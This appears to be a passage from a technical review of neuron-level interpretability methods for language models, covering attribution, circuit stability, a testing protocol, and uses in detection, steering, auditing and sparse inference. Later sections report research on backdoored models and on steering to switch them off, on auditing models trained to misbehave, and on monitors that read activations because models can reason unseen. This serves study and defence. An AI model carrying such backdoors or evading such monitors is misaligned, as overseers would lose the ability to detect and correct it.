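The choice of output measure had a clearer effect. An older method scores neurons by the probability of the right letter among all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppressing the neurons it selected lowered the probability of all four letters on 272 of 300 questions, so these neurons seem to have promoted answering with a letter in general. Suppressing good neurons chosen by NeuronLLM did this on 81 questions.

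The multiple-choice format may still explain part of NeuronLLM's results. Li and colleagues found 100 neurons, shared between four tasks, that lowered accuracy on all of them, by 39% on average in Llama 2 7B. They interpreted these neurons as shared language abilities. But all four tasks used the same layout, so the neurons might instead help the model read the options or choose a letter. Testing them on questions without options could distinguish these explanations.

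### Neurons that look different on another dataset

Even when a neuron's response is real, one dataset may show only part of it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer suggested three different meanings depending on the dataset, including one in a collection of books. Directions made up of several neurons had the same problem. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in that study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The survey also reports that some directions in BERT's activations did keep a consistent meaning across datasets.

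If researchers run attribution on news articles to find a neuron, then ablate it on other news articles, the effect they measure may be entirely real. But they would be wrong to name the neuron after a topic in the news and expect that name to hold for other kinds of text.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one next token should be less vulnerable to the illusion, because they are likely to promote that token whatever the context. This fits the earlier example of the "John" neuron, whose output was more consistent than its input. The prompts that most activated each neuron in the study also came from at least two different kinds of text. But the paper acknowledges that its argument doesn't rule out the illusion, because a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text.

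In a November 2026 post, testingthewaters raised the same issue in the dispute about clean neurons, asking which texts Goodfire had based its claims on. One test the post proposes is to invent a random process, give the model a list of observations from it, and ask for the next one. No description of a neuron could then rely on familiar text. The post reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail.

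### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when the prompts change. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, so the results apply only indirectly to neurons. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than a given one.

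They first patched individual connections in GPT-2 Small and recorded each one's effect on every prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the average. With 100 prompts, the average would be uncertain by about 5% in the first case and at least 10% in the second. Such errors matter little for a connection with a very high score, but connections near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit from one sample of prompts to the next.

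In the main test, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated the search on each new dataset and compared the circuits. Overlap is again the number of shared connections divided by the number of connections in at least one circuit.

| Change between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree |
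|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

With an overlap of 0.561, two circuits of 100 connections would have about 72 in common. Paraphrasing changes the circuits less than resampling does, but the rows are not fully comparable because the agreement task had no paraphrased version.

Many of the circuits also reproduced the model poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for the naming task had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from failed searches, which would make it weak evidence about circuits that work. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples. They add that a changing circuit may contain a stable core.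 The agreement neurons in Pythia-1b support this idea, because two scoring variants shared most of their top neurons but far fewer of the lower-ranked ones.

An unstable selection is not always overfitted. In the two-neuron model from the first section, a slight change in the prompts could change which of the two interchangeable neurons the search finds. Testing on new prompts would distinguish this case from a neuron that fit the original prompts by chance, because both interchangeable neurons would still work.

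*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search 1,000 times, removing examples at random each time, and keeps only the components selected consistently. The paper reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 runs on each of 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. These runs differed in their random seeds, which is an easier test than resampling the data, and the method is designed to produce stable results. Stable selections can also be wrong. A component that responds to a cue present in every example would still be selected no matter which examples were removed, and the most reproducible rankings in the earlier weight-zeroing test were by far the worst.

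### New tasks and retrained models

If a selection also works on a new task, it probably doesn't depend only on the wording of the old one. Arora and colleagues took the Matryoshka ranking from each task in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on every other task. Rankings transferred strongly between addition, subtraction and questions about months, and all three placed the same two attention heads near the top. Rankings transferred better between tasks with more similar scores. They covered only about 1,000 candidates, which were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The best irrelevant candidate would be about 3.3 standard errors above zero, so chance finds are less of a problem than with neurons, which are far more numerous. For single neurons, the closest evidence is that separate searches on months, weekdays and hours selected almost only neurons that the search on addition had also found.

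Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested both new tasks and retraining. They trained models on two tasks in which a memorised answer conflicts with the one reached by reasoning. In one, the model reads facts that imply Vicky is crimson, although training has linked her name with another colour. In the other, it adds four numbers, but training has taught it to give an arbitrary code whenever the last two are one of ten memorised pairs. Reordering the same information sometimes made a model switch from memory to reasoning, which gave the researchers closely matched examples of the two behaviours.

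Their "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's normalised hidden state. They selected the 5% to 10% that correlated best with the type of answer and shifted them by a multiple of the average difference. For Llama 3.2 3B, they trained only an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. They later trained a second adapter from a different random seed. The table shows how often the answer switched as intended.

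| Coordinates shifted | Colours, memory to reasoning | Colours, reasoning to memory | Sums, memory to reasoning | Sums, reasoning to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, original adapter | 65.9% | 50.9% | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| Random, with the same shifts | 73.2% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected, retrained adapter | 62.5% | 54.8% | 77.1% | 57.4% |
| Selected on the other task | 65.9% | 22.8% | 15.4% | 9.3% |

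In the first column, shifting random coordinates moved the model from memory to reasoning on colours slightly more often than shifting the selected ones, so the other results in that column are not evidence that the selection was right. In the remaining columns, the selected coordinates did much better than random ones and kept most of their effect with the retrained adapter. Their effect on the other task was weak.

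For the tests on the retrained adapter and the other task, Huang and colleagues used a different control. They gave random coordinates random shifts as large as the largest original one, and the model never produced the memorised or the reasoned answer. This suggests that the shifts broke the model, which makes this control a poor comparison. The control in the table, which reuses the original shifts, would have been more informative.

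The retraining test also covers only a narrow case. The second adapter was attached to the same frozen model, so each coordinate kept much of its original role. If researchers retrained the whole model from a new random start, there would be no reason to expect a coordinate with a given number to do the same job. They would have to repeat the search and compare what the selected neurons do.

### A protocol for testing a set of neurons

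The following steps would catch most of these problems in a study of one behaviour. The numbers are starting points for a study with a few hundred prompt pairs.

1. **Define the behaviour first.** Write down which prompts it covers and which similar prompts it does not, along with the output measure, the ablation method and the number of neurons to select.
2. **Split the prompts by content.** Use about 300 pairs for the search, 100 for choosing settings and at least 150 for the final test. Put each noun, verb or fact in only one of these sets, and reserve at least one template and one source of text for the final test.
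3. **Remove lucky answers.** For multiple-choice questions, shuffle the options and reword the question. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in most versions, and include some tasks without options.
4. **Measure what chance would produce.** Store every neuron's score on every pair. Then multiply all the scores from each pair by either 1 or −1 at random, average them again and note the largest result. This keeps the correlations between neurons intact. If the highest real average exceeds the largest from each of 20 such runs, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Use more runs for a stricter test.
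5. **Repeat the search.** Resample the search pairs 100 times and report how often each neuron is selected. If the average overlap is below 0.8, describe the frequently selected neurons as a core and the others as uncertain.
6. **Test the final list once.** Measure faithfulness and completeness on the reserved prompts. Compare the results with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer and similar activations, and measure the damage to unrelated text.
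7. **Change the setting.** Try the same neurons on a related task and a retrained adapter, or repeat the search at another checkpoint. If the claim is that training created these neurons, run the search on a copy of the model with random weights too.
8. **Report every attempt.** State how many scores, circuit sizes and intervention strengths were tried, and include the tests that failed.

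## Evidence from use: detection, steering, auditing and faster inference

Neurons that do well in circuit tests may still be useless for anything else, so practical applications are an independent check on the selection. A detector only needs neurons whose activations correlate with its target, even if the model never uses them. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, needs neurons that affect the output. Skipping neurons to save computation requires correctly identifying which ones the model can do without, even when all of them are skipped at once.

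### Detecting harmful text without labelled examples

People can monitor a model by reading what it writes, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read activations could help, but most require training on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single MLP neurons in open-weight models could be used for monitoring without labelled examples.

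Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activate each one most strongly, an automatic description of the neuron, and a readout of its output vector. The readout came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients, and the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer for reading out the concepts that the layer represents (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Multiplying an output vector directly by the model's final matrix, as in the first section, ignores what later layers do with that vector.

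The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both results are plausible. A neuron can respond to a topic even when none of the expected words appear. But a linear probe on the same layer could put all its weight on that neuron, so with enough labelled data the probe should do at least as well. Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when nobody has collected labelled examples yet.

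Accurate detection doesn't show that the neurons affect the model's response. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons" and reports that patching only their activations restored safe behaviour. It also reports that a detector reading the same neurons can predict whether a response will be harmful before the model starts it. The patching result is better evidence of a causal role than detection alone, but 5% is not a small selection. It would be about 23,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

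Labels can also mislead the search. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looks for safety neurons in models that process both images and text. It labels prompts by whether the model refuses, to avoid selecting neurons that merely recognise harmful content such as weapons. But it keeps only harmful prompts that the model refused and safe prompts that it answered, so harmful content and refusal still coincide perfectly, and the probe alone can't separate them. The later stages therefore matter more. Activation patching tests the candidates, and repeated ablation looks for backup neurons that take over when others are removed.

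### Steering with a neuron's output vector

A neuron adds h_j d_j to the residual stream whenever the context activates it. To steer the model, researchers can add the same vector themselves:

x_new = x + c × d_j

where c sets the strength. The vector d_j is already in the model's weights, so it needs no training. Its sign requires some care. The "John" neuron from the section on surveys promotes that name only through negative activations, so steering towards "John" requires a negative c.

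Shone and Dunlap found that neuron output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods. This supports interpreting neurons by their output vectors, but it is weaker evidence about attribution, because adding a vector that promotes "John" should make the name more likely even if the neuron it came from never contributes to the behaviour under study.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, in a benchmark called AxBench. Prompting the model worked best, followed by fine-tuning. A neuron vector that matches a trained steering vector may therefore still do worse than a prompt.

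A direction that detects something can fail at steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic's researchers had used to detect backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user looking for a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

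Changing a neuron that serves several purposes is likely to have side effects. The safety neurons in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* overlap considerably with neurons for helpfulness but are distinct from those for reasoning. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the models less safe, and activating them as safety training does made the models less helpful.

### Auditing fine-tuned models

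An auditor often has a fine-tuned model and its base model, but doesn't know what the fine-tuning was meant to change. Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, neurons in the same position, for example neuron 500 in layer 10, usually have similar roles in both models, so the auditor can compare the models neuron by neuron.

Shone and Dunlap tried the comparison on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's trait from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that find them from the weights. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that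 neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, descriptions of a base model's neurons could remain useful after fine-tuning. Most of the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seem to leave hazardous knowledge in the model.

Model organisms may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of fine-tuned and base models on the first few tokens of random web text. The differences alone revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding them to the fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text very similar to its fine-tuning data. An audit can therefore succeed on such a model without identifying the neurons behind the behaviour. Harder tests would use models fine-tuned on many subjects and check whether comparing neurons finds anything these differences miss.

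### Neurons for a language that don't help with tasks in it

Several studies have found neurons that are active mainly in one language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these neurons could improve the performance of Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo in languages with little training data.

Their main selection method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts with the probability P_l that a neuron's activation is positive on Wikipedia text in language l. It divides these probabilities by their sum, so that the resulting shares p_l add up to 1, and computes

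LAPE = −Σ p_l log p_l

A low value means a few languages account for most of the neuron's activity. With 16 languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores 2.77. A neuron active 30% of the time in Hindi and 1% of the time in every other language scores 1.54. A second method, which counted how often activations exceeded a high percentile rather than how often they exceeded zero, selected mostly different neurons.

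Mondal and colleagues trained the models on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers a question about a passage. During the test, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with a fixed value from Wikipedia text. The table shows accuracy on XNLI and the percentage of exactly matching answers on XQuAD for Llama with LAPE.

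| Task and language | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |

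No replacement value helped consistently. The largest gain was for Chinese with the second selection method, from 56 to 61, and it did not recur in other languages. Zeroing a language's neurons made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but barely affected its XNLI performance. Mondal and colleagues take this as a sign that zeroing does not harm tasks much, but zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered XQuAD scores by 9 to 23 points.

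Fine-tuning the selected neurons did not improve performance either. On Hindi XNLI, Llama's accuracy was 74.9% whether the researchers trained the English neurons, the Hindi neurons or both, and training random neurons gave similar results.

The study is good evidence that a neuron can be active for a language without being useful for a task in that language. These neurons may help the model write Hindi words, while other components, shared between languages, determine whether one sentence follows from another. But the experiments don't rule out every way of using the neurons. Replacing activations with their mean is a form of ablation, so multiplying them by a constant would have been a better way to strengthen the neurons. The fine-tuning test also had little chance of success. Neurons selected for being inactive outside Hindi should learn little from English examples, and every run also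 trained the attention layers, which may already have provided most of the possible gain.

### Skipping neurons to save computation

If a model needs only some of its neurons for each token, a computer could skip the rest. Skipping them doesn't reduce accuracy in older models with ReLU, where many activations are exactly zero, but it changes the output at least slightly in Llama 3 and other recent models. *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used attribution scores to decide which MLP neurons and attention heads to skip for each input.

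Their starting point is attribution patching with a baseline of zero (activation × gradient), with the next token's log probability as the output measure. But skipping neurons in one layer changes the activations and gradients in later layers, so the scores there go out of date. Suppose an early neuron has an activation a of 1, and a later neuron partly compensates for it:

m = a + b, where b = max(0, 1.1 − a)

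With a = 1, b is 0.1 and the output is 1.1. Raising a slightly lowers b by the same amount, so a's gradient and score are 0, while b's score is 0.1. Both neurons look dispensable, and either can be skipped on its own with little effect. Skipping a raises b to 1.1 and leaves the output unchanged, and skipping b only lowers the output to 1.0. But skipping both reduces the output to 0. Once a is skipped, b's score should be 1.1 instead of 0.1.

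Recomputing the scores after each layer would fix this, but it takes too many passes. Song and colleagues instead derive limits on the error that skipping neuron i causes in later layers. It lies between 0 and the size of the neuron's activation times the length of the layer's gradient vector. They add half of the upper limit to each score:

corrected score = h_i r_i + ½ × |h_i| × √(r_1² + r_2² + … + r_n²)

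where r_i is the gradient at neuron i. The factor of ½ comes from measurements on Microsoft's Phi-2, where the average error was 0.467 of the upper limit. In the example, if the gradient vector of a's layer has a length of 1, a's score rises from 0 to 0.5, which makes the method less likely to skip it.

The derivation assumes that the scores in every layer have the same total, which is not true of gated MLP blocks. In the gated unit from the section on gradients, with inputs of 2 and 3, the plain gradient scores of the two earlier neurons add up to 11.8, while the unit's own score is 5.3. For models such as Llama 3, the correction is therefore a rule of thumb that has to be tested in experiments.

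The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It measured BLEU, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Share kept active | Corrected score | Activation size | Absolute value of activation × gradient | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
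| 80% | 27.8 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| 60% | 26.1 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 21.7 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The score that worked well for finding circuits in earlier sections performs worst here. Its lowest values belong to neurons that strongly oppose the predicted token, so skipping the lowest-scoring neurons first changes the output a great deal. Taking the absolute value keeps these neurons from being skipped first and improves the results.

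Song and colleagues report skipping up to 70% of neurons with an accuracy loss below 5%, but they measure the loss in BLEU points. For Llama-3-8B with 40% of neurons kept, the drop of 4.9 points is 18% of the original score. MobiLlama-0.5B starts at only 5.45, so it would lose little more than five points even if it failed completely. Losses were larger on other tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, German-to-English translation fell from 48.7 to 40.6 when the method skipped 10% of neurons and to 0.2 when it skipped half. Accuracy on a three-way classification task fell from 77% to 35% with half skipped, which is close to guessing.

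The method's advantage over ranking by activation size is hard to explain. The square root in the formula is the same for every neuron in a layer, so ranking neurons by the correction alone would be the same as ranking them by activation size. The correction also makes up most of the total for nearly every neuron. At most 100 neurons in a layer can have a gradient larger than a tenth of the gradient vector's length, because the squared gradients sum to the squared length. For the other 99% of Llama's neurons in that layer, the attribution score is at most a fifth of the correction. Since the method keeps the same share of neurons in every layer, it should skip mostly the same ones as a ranking by activation size within each layer.

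The results for activation size are also odd. When Song and colleagues skipped only MLP neurons in Phi-2, skipping the least active 20% lowered BLEU from 33.9 to 24.3, but skipping 60% lowered it no further. Tigges and colleagues found that the least active neurons hardly matter, although they measured the prediction of existing text, where one bad token can't affect the rest of an answer. A few neurons with very large gradients might account for the difference between the rankings, or Song and colleagues may have applied the rankings differently. Until someone separates these explanations, the experiment shows that one method works better than its baselines, but not that attribution is a better guide than activation size to which parts of a model can be skipped.

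The accuracy tests computed new scores for every forward pass, which takes more computation than skipping neurons saves. For practical use, Song and colleagues instead propose training a small network to predict which neurons to skip, and its mistakes would add to the losses above. Their timing test covered loading the model and running one forward pass. Keeping 30% of neurons reduced Phi-2's time from 1.59 to 1.06 seconds and its memory use by 43%, but lowered its BLEU score from 33.9 to 26.8. Keeping 60% took 1.78 seconds, longer than the intact model, because sparse matrices need extra bookkeeping.
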